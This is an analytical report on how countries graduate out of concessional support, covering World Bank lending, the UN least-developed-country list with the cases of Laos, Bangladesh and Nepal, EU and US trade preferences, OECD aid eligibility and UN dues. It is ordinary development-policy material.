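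The paper illustrates a possible rule with three tests: income at twice the cutoff for about two replenishments, a low or moderate risk of debt distress, and access to financial markets as the International Monetary Fund defines it. Kosovo and Uzbekistan pass all three and would move fully to the IBRD. Guyana would also do so because it is a high-income country. Countries that pass two tests would move too, but would receive some of the new cheaper loans.

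Letting countries graduate by passing any two tests would produce at least one odd result. Benin passes the debt and market access tests, so it would move to the IBRD with an income of $1,430 per person, only $65 above the new cutoff. Bangladesh, with nearly twice Benin's income, would be treated the same way. The rule would need a minimum income to avoid this.

Market access is also hard to measure. The authors call bond sales a crude proxy for it. They count seven international bonds issued by Sri Lanka since 2020, but those replaced bonds on which it had defaulted. Honduras is one of their main examples of a country that the Bank wrongly considers uncreditworthy, yet it fails the market test in their scoring.

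Their evidence on default is stronger. Over forty years, governments defaulted on an average of 0.77 per cent of loans from development banks, which eventually recovered almost everything. For low-income countries the rate was 1.11 per cent. But many of those loans carried easy terms, and the banks had chosen the borrowers carefully. A country that reliably repays a 31-year loan at 1.3 per cent might not be able to repay a 20-year loan at 4.5 per cent. The authors accept that moving these countries would lower the quality of the IBRD's loans. It would also eventually reduce the repayments IDA relies on, a third of which come from blend countries.

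They can point to one similar case, the Asian Development Bank, which in 2015 moved its cheap loans onto the same balance sheet as its ordinary ones and kept its top credit rating. Pakistan and Bangladesh borrow from it on that basis.

The least risky proposal is to end the borrower's control over the credit assessment. The Bank could assess every gap country on a fixed schedule and still decide that some are not ready. That would leave room for judgement in a case like Ghana's, but Guyana could no longer delay an assessment by not requesting one. Negotiations on IDA's next replenishment are due to start in early 2027, and whatever donors agree would apply from July 2028.

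## Leaving the United Nations list of least developed countries

The scores behind the UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs) are public, unlike the World Bank's judgements of creditworthiness. Anyone can check whether a country qualifies to leave, so governments that want to stay on the list argue mostly about when they should leave.

### What the scores measure

The income criterion is GNI per capita averaged over three years. The other two criteria are indices from 0 to 100:

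- The Human Assets Index covers child mortality, maternal mortality, stunted growth, adult literacy, completion of lower secondary school, and the balance between girls and boys who complete it.
- The Economic and Environmental Vulnerability Index covers the share of farming, forestry and fishing in the economy, remoteness, dependence on a few exports, swings in export earnings, swings in farm output, victims of disasters, and the shares of people living on low coasts and in drylands.

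Each part of an index counts equally. In 2024 Nepal scored 72 for disaster victims and 58.5 for dependence on a few exports, but zero for low-lying coasts because it is landlocked, according to UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025) of Nepal. Its average over the eight parts was 29.7, a passing score.

Neither index measures how much a country would lose by leaving the list. Bangladesh earns about 85 per cent of its export income from clothing, most of which enters foreign markets duty-free because Bangladesh is an LDC. Yet UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025) gives Bangladesh only 31 for export concentration, well below Nepal's score, and the index does not cover reliance on trade preferences. The scores can therefore show that a country is no longer among the poorest and most fragile, but not that it can manage without the benefits.

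The 2024 review used these thresholds for joining and leaving:

| Criterion | To join the list | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| GNI per capita | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human Assets Index | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or more | 32 or less |

Nepal's income was in the gap, too high for joining and slightly too low for leaving.

A country usually qualifies to leave the list by passing two tests at two successive reviews, but it can also qualify on income alone. This second route is for countries, often oil exporters, whose income has grown much faster than their health and schooling have improved. Equatorial Guinea left the list this way in 2017. In 2024 the income-only route required $3,918 per person, three times the usual threshold. In 2021 it required only twice the usual threshold, and at that multiple Bangladesh would have qualified on income alone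 in 2024.

### Where a country can gain time

After a country first qualifies to leave the list, UN staff assess how leaving would affect it and profile its vulnerabilities, and its government gives its own view. The Committee for Development Policy considers all of this at the second review. After that, governments decide, first in the Economic and Social Council and then in the General Assembly.

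| Stage | What normally happens | Delays so far |
|---|---|---|
| Second review | The committee recommends graduation | It held back Nepal in 2018 and Myanmar in 2024 |
| Council | It endorses the recommendation | It has put off Tuvalu since 2012, Kiribati since 2018 and Djibouti since 2024 |
| Assembly | It takes note and sets a date, normally three years ahead | It took four years to act on Equatorial Guinea |
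| Preparatory period | The country prepares and then leaves | The Assembly has extended the period for seven countries |

Before 2026 the Assembly had granted five such extensions, each for three years. Three of them followed natural disasters. The Assembly approved the Maldives' graduation on 20 December 2004, and six days later the Indian Ocean tsunami caused damage worth more than half of the country's annual output. Samoa received its extension after a tsunami in 2009, and Vanuatu after a cyclone in 2015. All three countries graduated on their new dates.

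Solomon Islands received the fifth extension, after natural disasters and internal instability, and is due to leave in December 2027. Angola had qualified on income alone when oil was expensive, and after the price fell, the Assembly moved its exit from 2021 to 2024. Angola stopped meeting the criteria soon after the original date and is still on the list.

Nine countries have left the list since the UN created it in 1971. The WTO gives their exit years, and the table counts in whole calendar years.

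| Country | Joined | Final recommendation | Left | Years on the list | Years from recommendation to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 1971 | 1991 | 1994 | 23 | 3 |
| Cabo Verde | 1977 | 2003 | 2007 | 30 | 4 |
| Maldives | 1971 | 2003 | 2011 | 40 | 8 |
| Samoa | 1971 | 2006 | 2014 | 43 | 8 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1982 | 2009 | 2017 | 35 | 8 |
| Vanuatu | 1985 | 2012 | 2020 | 35 | 8 |
| Bhutan | 1971 | 2018 | 2023 | 52 | 5 |
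| São Tomé and Príncipe | 1982 | 2018 | 2024 | 42 | 6 |
| Laos | 1971 | 2021 | 2026 | 55 | 5 |

Laos, with nearly eight million people, is the largest of the nine. Bangladesh has more than 170 million and accounts for a fifth of all LDC exports, according to the *Bangladesh Graduation Readiness Assessment* by UN-OHRLLS, the UN office that supports these countries. Earlier exits are therefore a poor guide to what will happen when Bangladesh leaves.

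### Laos leaves on schedule

Laos met the income and human assets criteria in 2018 and all three criteria in 2021. It left the list on the date the General Assembly set in 2021.

Laos's results weakened while it waited to leave the list. Between the 2024 review and the 2025 monitoring, its income fell by about 5 per cent to $2,375 per person and its vulnerability score rose to 30.6, close to the limit of 32. The later figures are in the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Enhanced monitoring of countries that are graduating or have graduated* (2025), which also warned of high inflation, a falling currency and mounting debt. Interest made up 16 per cent of government spending in 2025, compared with 10 per cent for health and education combined, according to The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*.

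Laos could have made a respectable case for a delay because of these problems, but it did not ask for one. Many of its exports will stay duty-free in Asian markets under existing trade agreements, so it had less to lose than Bangladesh, although its garment makers who sell to the EU are at risk. *Laos on track to graduate from Least Developed Country status this year* (The Star, January 2026) explained that the UN's procedures, not individual governments, determine who leaves the list. That is formally true, but both governments that asked for more time in 2026 received it.

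### Bangladesh goes from 2024 to 2026 to 2029

Bangladesh joined the list in 1975 and met all three criteria in 2018 and 2021. The standard three years would have ended in 2024, but the pandemic extension moved the date to 2026. In 2024 the UN Committee for Development Policy considered a further extension and found it "unnecessary" (*Monitoring of countries graduating from the list of LDCs*, 2024). A year later it described the country as well on track.

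Exporters disagreed and lobbied for a delay throughout 2025. The interim government, which took over after the 2024 uprising, at first seemed to favour a delay but then decided against it (Khatun, 2026, *Deferring Bangladesh's LDC graduation and the road ahead*). An elected government took office on 17 February 2026 and the next day asked for three more years.

It applied under the committee's crisis response process. A government normally starts the process with a written request, though the committee can act on its own after extreme weather or conflict. The committee then considers whether external shocks have seriously disrupted preparations for leaving the list or created a significant risk that the country will stop meeting the criteria for leaving. Solomon Islands was the first country to use the process. In its 2025 report, the committee admitted that it didn't have clear guidelines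 on how to respond or enough up-to-date data. It also found some governments reluctant to declare a crisis because of how that might look abroad.

Bangladesh could not argue that it failed the graduation criteria, so its request to defer graduation depended on showing that shocks had disrupted its preparations. By 2026 its income was $2,921 per person, against an updated threshold of $1,346, and the committee saw a "very low risk" that it would fall below the thresholds, as quoted in The Financial Express' *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation likely to be deferred* (2026).

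The government listed nine shocks. The committee had already considered four of them in 2024, when it saw no need for more time, according to LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the assessment. These were the after-effects of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, tighter global finance and the slow recovery of trade. The other five had appeared or worsened since then:

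- conflict in the Middle East and the Red Sea;
- growing uncertainty in the trading system;
- newly reported irregularities in Bangladesh's banks;
- the change of government after the uprising;
- a shortage of funds for more than a million Rohingya refugees.

The strongest evidence for Bangladesh's request came after the government made it. War broke out in Iran on 28 February, ten days after the government's letter, and threatened gas shipments from Qatar, which supplies 78 per cent of Bangladesh's imports of liquefied natural gas. A month later, WTO ministers failed to extend several exemptions for LDCs. The new government had decided to make the request before either event, so the war probably made the request easier to grant but cannot explain the decision.

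The Assembly's resolution, as reported by Ajker Patrika, notes the committee's view that the framework does not recognise domestic political transitions as grounds for an extension. This limit is sensible, because otherwise any new government could ask for time to make its own plans. However, the committee thought the complexity of Bangladesh's transition deserved consideration, since domestic problems had made the external shocks worse and left the government less able to respond. The committee thus gave some weight to a ground that the framework excludes, and the next government to apply after an upheaval can cite this as a precedent.

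The committee supported an extension on condition that Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms, according to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*. It preferred a shorter extension because a longer one delays the benefits of leaving, mainly the pressure on companies to become more productive once they lose tariff preferences. But according to The Financial Express, it also noted that a three-year extension would match all five earlier ones. This precedent seems to have outweighed the committee's own analysis.

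The Council passed the matter to the Assembly on 21 July without objection. Bangladesh promised that this would be a "one-off request", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The EU supported the decision but would not accept a rushed timetable in the Assembly, where it wanted time to study the case. *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* mentions that Bangladesh's foreign minister was the Assembly's president that year and chaired the meeting that granted the extension.

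### Nepal's smaller stake in trade

Nepal met the human assets and vulnerability criteria in 2015, 2018, 2021 and 2024, but missed the income threshold every time. The committee could have recommended it for graduation after the second pass, in 2018, but Nepal was still recovering from the 2015 earthquake and asked to wait. The committee recommended graduation in 2021. Nepal first met all three criteria in the committee's 2025 monitoring, with income of $1,404 per person. In May 2026, it asked for three more years to prepare.

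The argument about lost exports is much weaker for Nepal. The International Trade Centre, a UN and WTO agency, estimated that tariff changes could reduce Nepal's exports by 4.3 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*. Nepal told the Council that its exports were below 5 per cent of GDP, so the loss would be roughly 0.2 per cent of GDP.

Nepal put more emphasis on the political upheaval of September 2025 and on the Middle East, where many Nepalis work and send money home. Staying on the list would at most preserve some grants and cheap loans, which would help if remittances stopped but would not protect the jobs themselves. Analysts cited in The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal reports its unreadiness to graduate from least developed country club* (2026) say successive governments made poor use of the time they had already gained.

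A more persuasive reason appeared in August, when a flood in central Nepal caused losses that a preliminary estimate puts at about $1.95 billion, or more than 4 per cent of GDP. B360 Nepal points out that the committee had finished its assessment and the Council had acted by then. The Assembly granted the extension in the same resolution as Bangladesh's. If the 2029 date holds, Nepal will have taken fourteen years to leave the list after first meeting the criteria, and Bangladesh eleven, compared with the eight years Laos took.

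### Smooth transition in practice

During the preparatory period, a government writes a smooth transition strategy, a plan for replacing or doing without the benefits it will lose. Laos adopted its strategy in 2023, with 22 actions on public finances, trade, jobs and preparation for disasters. Nepal's appeared in early 2024. Bangladesh did not finish its strategy until February 2025, more than three years into its five-year preparatory period. Bhutan and São Tomé and Príncipe instead put their transition measures in their national development plans, which may give ministries more reason to carry them out.

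Some benefits continue after exit. The EU and the United Kingdom each let a country keep their duty-free access for LDCs for three more years, so Laos will have this access until late 2029. After those three years, a country has to qualify for one of their less generous schemes, sign a trade agreement or pay the normal tariffs.

In October 2023 WTO members encouraged countries that grant trade preferences to LDCs to phase out those preferences after a country graduates, but did not oblige them to. In 2024 ministers decided that, for three years after graduation, other members should show restraint in bringing disputes against a former LDC, and it can still receive technical assistance reserved for LDCs. Neither decision extends LDCs' exemptions from WTO rules, including the one that lets Bangladesh's drug companies copy patented medicines. A separate programme, the Enhanced Integrated Framework,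 can support a former LDC's exporters for up to five years.

The committee keeps monitoring countries after they leave the list and has proposed nine years as a standard period. But it has no money or trade benefits to offer, and it noted in its 2025 report that its direct role in support was limited to extending the preparatory period. A government in difficulty therefore has good reason to ask for a later graduation date, even when a loan or a trade concession would help more.

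### Whether the extra time helps

Clothing factories employ more than four million people in Bangladesh, most of them women, so a sudden loss of orders would do great harm. A WTO study in 2020 estimated the loss at 14 per cent of exports, whereas the UN's trade and development body now projects 32 per cent if all preferences end. Bangladesh also faces growing competition in the EU, which finished negotiating a trade agreement with India in January 2026 and is due to admit Vietnam's exports free of tariffs from 2027. Three more years would give Bangladesh time to negotiate agreements of its own, as it did with Japan in February 2026.

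Yet the extension protects exporters less in the short term than its supporters suggest. If Bangladesh had left in November 2026, it would have kept duty-free access to the EU and the United Kingdom until late 2029. The United States gives LDCs no trade preferences, and the agreement with Japan covers about 97 per cent of Bangladesh's exports. Bangladesh's immediate losses would have come mostly from smaller markets and the end of its WTO exemptions. In Europe, the extension delays the higher tariffs from late 2029 to late 2032.

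Critics reply that Bangladesh did too little with the two extra years it received in 2021. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* argues that a deferral moves the deadline without reducing the work required. Recent figures support the critics. The share of bank loans in default rose from 30.6 per cent in December 2025 to 32.3 per cent in March 2026, and tax revenue fell from 7.2 per cent of GDP to below 7 per cent in a year. Some of the bad loans may only have come to light after the uprising, and few governments could have reformed their banks and taxes then. But the committee identified both problems as priorities for the new extension, and both were getting worse when Bangladesh asked for it.

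It is also unclear what would prevent another delay past 2029. LightCastle Partners reports that the committee will not support another extension, but also that Bangladesh faces no penalty for failing to carry out the reforms. The Assembly makes the decision and could again grant more time than the committee advises.

Expectations are shifting for other countries too. UNB reports that ministers have taken note of a committee finding that, under present conditions, countries need at least five years to prepare instead of the standard three, and might need three more after that. Thirteen countries, including Cambodia, Senegal, Uganda and Tanzania, are now at some stage of the process, and their governments have seen two requests for delay succeed in one year.

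Part of the incentive to postpone arises because the EU and the United Kingdom count their three years of duty-free access from the day a country leaves the list, so every postponement extends that access. They could instead set the end date for access when the Assembly first sets an exit date, so that a later delay would not benefit exporters in those markets. That would discourage weak requests for delay, but a country in the position of the Maldives in 2004 would need a separate exception.

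## Removing countries and products from trade preference schemes

The EU gives Bangladesh's exporters duty-free access and charges reduced tariffs on goods from some developing countries that are not LDCs. This kind of arrangement is called a generalised scheme of preferences (GSP). The importing government decides which countries and products qualify, and it can change the terms or withdraw a preference under its own law. Beneficiary countries can lobby against these changes but have no vote on them.

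The EU's GSP, which dates from 1971, has three levels. Standard GSP suspends tariffs on most products that the EU considers non-sensitive. It usually cuts tariffs on sensitive products by 3.5 percentage points, or by a fifth for textiles and clothing. GSP+ suspends most of the remaining tariffs for countries that depend on a few exports and carry out a list of conventions on rights, the environment and governance. The third level, for LDCs, removes duties on everything except arms. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026) replaces the scheme's 2012 rules on 1 January 2027 and keeps this structure.

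### Three years in a higher income class

Under both the old and the new rules, a country that is not an LDC loses standard GSP once the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or high-income for three consecutive years. The upper-middle-income class has recently started at an income of roughly $4,500 a person. The country keeps its preferences for at least a year after the decision.

A country also leaves the scheme if a trade agreement with the EU gives it equal or better access. The two arrangements overlap for two years. Vietnam left this way in 2023, but this was hardly graduation, because its exporters kept their access.

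The income rule removed China, Thailand, Ecuador and the Maldives on 1 January 2015. Indonesia follows on 1 January 2027, after the World Bank classed it as upper-middle-income in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Britain's own scheme has a similar rule and will remove Indonesia on the same day, according to the government notice *Country Graduation from the Developing Countries Trading Scheme* (2026).

Indonesia's case shows why the three-year wait is useful. The World Bank had already moved Indonesia into the upper-middle-income class in July 2020, then moved it back a year later because the pandemic had cut its income. A one-year test would have started its removal during a recession. The wait also makes it easier for a country to return than to leave, since a single year in a lower class breaks the three-year run and lets the country qualify again.

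This is close to automatic graduation. The World Bank compiles the income classes for its own purposes, and the European Commission applies them in a yearly review. The European Parliament or the member states can object within two months, but the country concerned has no formal say. Bangladesh asked the UN for three more years to prepare, but Indonesia could not make such a request to the EU. Its alternative was to negotiate a trade agreement with the EU, and those negotiations concluded in September 2025.

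Exporters can also work out in advance when their country will lose its preferences. The World Bank moved Sri Lanka up to the upper-middle-income group in July 2026. If it stays there in 2027 and 2028, it will probably lose its EU preferences on 1 January 2030.

### Graduating a product

The EU can also withdraw preferences from one group of a country's products while keeping them for the rest. It divides goods into sections, such as textiles or plastics. For each section, the Commission averages EU imports from a country over three years and divides the result by imports of the same goods from all countries in the scheme. If the share is above a threshold, the country loses its preference for the whole section. The Commission repeats the calculation every three years and can suspend or restore preferences.

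| Section | Threshold in 2014 | 2015–2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sections | 17.5% | 57% | 47% |
| Textiles; clothing | 14.5% | 47.2% | 37% |
| Live plants and flowers; oils and fats; minerals | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Suppose a country sells the EU €3.6 billion, €4 billion and €4.4 billion of textiles in three successive years, an average of €4 billion. If the EU's textile imports from all GSP countries average €10 billion, the country's share is 40 per cent. That is below the threshold for 2026 but above the one for 2027, so the country would lose its preference under the new rules. For cloth with a normal tariff of 8 per cent and a GSP rate of 6.4 per cent, the duty on a €1 million shipment would rise from €64,000 to €80,000.

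Now suppose another country, which supplied €2 billion of the €10 billion, leaves the scheme. The first country's share rises to 50 per cent, although it sells no more than before. China's exit had this effect on a much larger scale, which is why the main thresholds more than tripled in 2015. The new regulation lowers those thresholds just as Indonesia's departure pushes up the shares of the remaining countries.

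The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1909* (2025) uses trade figures from 2021–2023 to suspend preferences for 2026 on twelve product sections from India, four from Indonesia and one, live plants and flowers, from Kenya. Indonesia and Kenya both leave the scheme on 1 January 2027, Kenya because of its trade agreement. LDCs and GSP+ countries are exempt from product graduation, so from 2027 the rule will matter mainly to India.

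Indian estimates of the loss differ widely. The commerce ministry put it at 2.66 per cent of exports to the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *EU GSP Suspension Impacts Only 2.66% Of India's Exports To Bloc*. The Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank, put it at 87 per cent, according to Textile Insights. The think tank probably counted everything in the affected sections, including goods that had lost their preference years earlier or were never subject to a tariff. It also included garments, although the Commission's list suspends preferences for textiles but not clothing.

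### The case for going sector by sector

Product graduation lets a scheme withdraw preferences for one product without deciding whether the whole country has developed. Kenya is a poor country with a very successful flower industry, and the EU could withdraw preferences for its flowers while keeping them for its other exports. The country also loses less than it would from full removal, so it should have less reason to fight the decision.

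The European Commission (2011) justified product graduation by arguing that successful exporters put pressure on much poorer countries that still need help. But the trade does not necessarily move to those countries. The Indian think tank expected orders to go to Bangladesh and to Vietnam, which is richer than India.

Market share also depends heavily on a country's size, as does the trade-share test that the United States proposed at the WTO. India has twelve suspended sections partly because it has 1.4 billion people.

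One of India's suspended sections covers cars, bicycles, aircraft and ships, so a bicycle maker can lose its preference because car makers did well. Narrower sections would be more accurate, but they would require more calculations and give exporters more chances to reclassify goods.

For rice, EU legislators have added a much faster trigger to protect European growers. If imports from a country exceed their ten-year average by 45 per cent at any point in a year, the Commission must suspend the preference immediately and impose a quota for the following year. Countries that supply no more than 6 per cent of the EU's rice imports are exempt. Cambodia's average for 2027 is 216,047 tonnes, so its trigger is about 313,000 tonnes. The trigger is a safeguard and does not measure Cambodia's development, but it shows that a government can act on a measured value within a year when it collects the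 data itself.

### American limits on single products

The United States started its GSP in 1976. Its product categories are much narrower than the EU's and can be as small as a single tariff line, such as gold rope necklaces. Under the competitive need limits, a country loses duty-free treatment for a product if, in one calendar year, it supplies at least half of American imports of that product or sells the United States more of it than a dollar limit allows. Congress set the limit at $75 million for 1996 and added $5 million a year, which made it $195 million in 2020.

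There are several ways around the limits:

- LDCs and the African countries in a separate American preference programme are exempt.
- The president may disregard the 50 per cent limit if total American imports of the product are small, which in 2020 meant up to $25 million.
- The 50 per cent limit does not apply if nobody made a competing product in the United States in any of the previous three calendar years.
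- Exporters, importers or governments can petition for a waiver, which the president may grant after taking advice from the US International Trade Commission.

A country that supplied $8 million of a $12 million market in 2020 would therefore be over the share limit but could keep its preference. One that sold $200 million in a $1 billion market would lose its preference unless it received a waiver, although it had only a fifth of the market. The dollar limit is predictable because another country's departure does not change it. But it does not adjust for market size, so countries reach it much sooner in a large industry than in a small one.

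### Removal by the president

American law requires the president to remove a country from its trade preference scheme once the World Bank classes that country as high-income. He can also remove a poorer country at his discretion, after giving Congress and the country 60 days' notice. He must consider the country's level of development and its treatment of workers, patents and American exports, so he can use the same power to graduate countries or to put pressure on them.

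| Removed | Announced | In effect | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan | January 1988 | January 1989 | Development and competitiveness |
| Turkey | March 2019 | 17 May 2019 | Development |
| India | March 2019 | 5 June 2019 | Failure to assure market access |

The four Asian economies had received more than half of the programme's benefits and had all grown rapidly, so their development was a strong reason to remove them eventually. Yet South Korea's income was only about $4,000 a person, less than half the level at which removal was then compulsory. The United States also had large trade deficits with the four and had been pressing them to open their markets or let their currencies rise. The deficits probably help to explain why it removed them when it did.

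Turkey's removal from the American preference programme is a more doubtful case of graduation. The administration cited Turkey's higher income, lower poverty and more varied exports. But it had opened its review in August 2018 over market access, after Turkey retaliated against American steel tariffs. Argentina had a higher income than Turkey and stayed in the programme.

The administration removed India after American dairy and medical-device companies complained that the country kept their products out. This was not graduation, because the administration did not claim that India had outgrown the programme. India was the largest beneficiary, with about $6 billion of duty-free exports in 2018. It responded within two weeks by hitting American goods with tariffs that it had threatened and repeatedly postponed since the steel dispute.

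These removals have had little practical effect on tariffs since 2020 because Congress let the whole programme lapse on 31 December of that year. In September 2026 Congress extended the separate African programme to the end of 2028, according to Addis Standard's *Ethiopia* (2026). Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti* reported that the law also covered Haiti. Neither article mentions a renewal of the GSP, so it still appears to be lapsed at the end of 2026. Congress has often restored the GSP after a lapse and refunded the duties collected in the meantime, but never after a gap this long.

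### What WTO law requires

Importing governments grant these preferences under the GATT's Enabling Clause, which describes such schemes as "generalized, non-reciprocal and non discriminatory". In 2002 India brought the dispute known as EC – Tariff Preferences, challenging extra preferences that the EU gave to twelve countries, including Pakistan, to help them fight the drug trade.

The panel ruled in 2003 that an importer had to give nearly all developing countries identical treatment. In April 2004 the Appellate Body reversed that part of the ruling. It held that an importer may distinguish between developing countries if it offers the same treatment to all those that share a need. The need must concern development, finance or trade, and the importer has to show that the need exists by an objective standard, such as one in an international agreement. The preference must also be capable of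 relieving that need.

The EU still lost because it had named twelve countries without publishing any criteria for choosing them, and another country with the same drug problem could not join. In 2005 the EU replaced the arrangement with GSP+, which is open to any country that meets the conditions.

The ruling favours criteria over lists of names, so the EU's income test should be fairly safe. EU legislators wrote the new regulation with the ruling in mind, and explained that richer countries do not share the needs of poorer ones. Market share is harder to defend as a measure of need, though the EU can argue that a successful industry no longer needs help. The United States' removal of India for keeping out American goods is harder still to justify, because preferences are supposed to be non-reciprocal. India did not bring a case, and winning one might have achieved little, since no WTO member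 is obliged to run a preference scheme.

### What happens after removal

Losing preferences may lead a country to open its own market. Çağlar Özden and Eric Reinhardt (2005), in *The perversity of preferences*, compared the trade policies of 154 developing countries between 1976 and 2000. Countries that the United States had removed from its GSP later adopted more liberal policies than those that stayed in it. The paper's explanation is that exporters with guaranteed access abroad have little reason to lobby against tariffs at home. Once they lose that access, they need their government to bargain for it by offering tariff cuts.

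The United States tended to remove successful exporters, which might have liberalised anyway. South Korea, for example, had begun cutting tariffs before 1989. The study tries to correct for this and finds the same pattern with several measures of trade policy. But its data end in 2000, and India responded to its removal in 2019 by raising tariffs.

Shushanik Hakobyan (2017), in *Export Competitiveness of Developing Countries and U.S. Trade Policy*, used detailed trade data to study products that had exceeded the competitive need limits. She found that a country's exports of a product fell after the product lost duty-free treatment. High exports under a preference therefore do not prove that an industry can compete without one. Phasing out the preference over several years would test this more gently than imposing the full tariff on a single date, and would let the importer restore the preference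 if exports collapsed.

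## Aid eligibility and United Nations dues set by formula

The World Bank's income classes, which the EU uses to end trade preferences, also determine which countries can receive aid, but countries lose aid eligibility at a much higher income. The Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of donor governments within the OECD, keeps a list of eligible countries, and donors may count only spending on those countries as official development assistance (ODA). According to Ritchie's October 2026 blog post, *Want to Keep More Countries Eligible for Aid?*, the list covers 141 countries and territories.

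### Three years above the high-income line

The DAC reviews its list every three years. It removes a country if the World Bank has classed it as high-income for three consecutive years by the time of the review. In 2023 the high-income threshold was a GNI per capita of $13,845. LDCs stay on the list whatever their income.

Besides applying an income test, the DAC excludes members of the G8 and the EU, as well as countries with a firm date for joining the EU. OECD's *When and why do countries stop being eligible for receiving official development* (2023) explains that the committee adopted the EU exclusion in 2005 with Bulgaria and Romania in mind, both middle-income countries that would otherwise have qualified. Ukraine could lose eligibility in the same way if it gets an accession date.

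Since 1970, 62 countries have left the list and 17 have joined it, according to the OECD. These are the removals since 2011:

| Year | Countries and territories removed |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Barbados, Croatia, Mayotte, Oman, Trinidad and Tobago |
| 2014 | Anguilla, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| 2018 | Chile, Seychelles, Uruguay |
| 2020 | Cook Islands |
| 2022 | Antigua and Barbuda |

Donors can keep helping a country after it leaves the list of eligible countries, but the money no longer counts towards their aid targets, and some donors have budgets they may spend only on listed countries. How much aid a country loses therefore depends on who its donors are. New Zealand, for example, still supports graduated countries in the Pacific but not elsewhere.

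### Palau returns and Nauru stays

In its 2020 review the DAC agreed to remove Antigua and Barbuda, Palau and Panama from the list, but gave them an exceptional extra year, until 1 January 2022, according to Hellenic Aid's *DAC List of ODA Recipients (2020 review)*. Only Antigua and Barbuda left for good. Panama's income fell below the income threshold before that date, so it stayed. Palau, which depends on tourism, left but returned after the pandemic pushed its income below the threshold.

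Palau could return because in 2018 the DAC had created a way for former recipients to regain eligibility, as Chadwick reported in *Donors agree to new rules on untied aid and eligibility*. The committee later made the process faster. If the World Bank's July figures show that a former recipient is no longer high-income, the DAC can now restore it immediately and backdate the decision to 1 January, as it did for Palau in 2022. As with the EU's trade preferences, leaving takes three years and returning takes only one. This suits small island economies, where a single storm or bad tourist season can change national income greatly.

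Nauru passed the three-year test but is still on the list because the DAC has twice delayed its graduation. The committee approved the graduation in 2023 but deferred it until January 2026. In November 2025 it postponed it again, to January 2027, on a proposal by Australia, New Zealand and Austria. RNZ's *Nauru's OECD 'graduation' postponed to 2027* (2025) puts aid to Nauru in 2023 at $38.4 million, or more than $3,000 for each of its roughly 12,000 people. Australia gave about $22 million of this and Japan $11 million. Terence Wood, a development researcher, expected Australia to continue its aid after graduation for strategic and domestic reasons, but thought Japan and New Zealand would probably stop theirs.

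The DAC first delayed the graduation of Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, because it wanted more reliable income data. According to Ritchie and Kenny's (2026) paper for the Center for Global Development, *Any Change to ODA Eligibility Should Lower the Graduation Criteria*, Britain then lobbied successfully for a further pause. Britain would probably have to support Montserrat anyway, so graduation would mainly stop Britain from counting the money as aid. Countries on the list have no vote on their own removal, but a donor can want a delay as much as the recipient does.

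It is not entirely clear how many donors must support a delay. Ritchie and Kenny write that a country graduates unless the DAC unanimously agrees to postpone, so one donor could insist on graduation. But OECD's *Draft Vision and Update on Discussions on Country eligibility and ODA graduation* (2026) makes removal "subject to consensus among DAC members", which means one donor could prevent it. The OECD's wording describes a noticeably less automatic process than the EU's income rule.

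Carreon reports in *Palau's OECD graduation delayed as review postponed to 2027* that the committee has since postponed the whole review from 2026 to 2027 while it reconsiders the criteria. Guyana and Panama have been above the high-income threshold since 2022. If they stay above it and the DAC decides in 2027 to remove them, they will leave the list in January 2028, about two and a half years after the World Bank published their third high-income result. The postponement also gives Palau, which is now high-income again, more time before it could be removed.

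### Whether income should remain the only measure

Small island states complain that income per person doesn't account for hurricanes, debt and the difficulty of borrowing. The DAC first responded by giving earlier warning of graduation. Under the OECD's *Strengthened Process for Graduation from the DAC List of ODA Recipients* (2025), OECD staff will write to a country's finance minister nine years before its expected exit, and the country can then plan for managing without aid. Early notice is easy to give, although Panama's case suggests that nine-year forecasts will often be wrong.

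In December 2025 the DAC listed seven options for changing the test. Members have focused on keeping income as the trigger and adding a few indicators, such as vulnerability to climate change. Under a variation, the committee would assess each country's readiness before deciding whether to remove it. The OECD acknowledges in its paper that this would end automatic removal and make the outcome less predictable. According to Kenny and Ritchie in *Don’t Change ODA Graduation Rules To Score Assistance to Rich Small States*, the DAC's chair suggested in September 2026 limiting any change to countries that are near the income threshold and depend heavily on aid.

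Ritchie and Kenny make a strong case against adding a vulnerability index. The main indices disagree so much that some countries' ranks differ by more than 100 places. Barbados, often cited as having lost aid too early, is less vulnerable than Greece and Latvia on every index with complete data. Although it is no longer eligible for ODA, it also received commitments worth about 7 per cent of its GDP from two development banks in 2025.

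One proposal would adjust income for local prices and lower the eligibility threshold to $25,000 per person. Fourteen countries would leave the list of aid recipients, including China, Mexico and Turkey, while Barbados and Nauru would return because living there is expensive. Adjusted income is the better measure because it tracks health and schooling more closely. But the World Bank sets no high-income threshold for adjusted income, so donors would have to choose the number themselves and could renegotiate it at every review.

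### How the UN calculates each state's dues

The United Nations divides its regular budget using a scale of assessments, which gives each member state a percentage. The percentage changes gradually with income, so no single line separates poor members from rich ones. The General Assembly adopts a new scale every three years.

An imaginary country has 50 million people, a national income of $250 billion and foreign debt of $80 billion. World income is $100 trillion, or $12,500 per person.

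1. **Share of income.** The country earns 0.25 per cent of world income.
2. **Debt.** The UN subtracts an eighth of the debt, on the assumption that countries repay over eight years. This leaves $240 billion, or $4,800 per person. High-income countries do not get this deduction.
3. **Low-income discount.** The country's income per person is 61.6 per cent below the world average. Its discount is 80 per cent of that gap, or 49.3 per cent, which reduces the $240 billion to about $122 billion. The country's rate is therefore about 0.12 per cent.
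4. **Floor and ceilings.** No state pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent, and no LDC pays more than 0.01 per cent.

States with above-average incomes pay for the low-income discounts. The UN does the whole calculation twice, once with three-year average incomes and once with six-year averages, and takes the mean of the two results.
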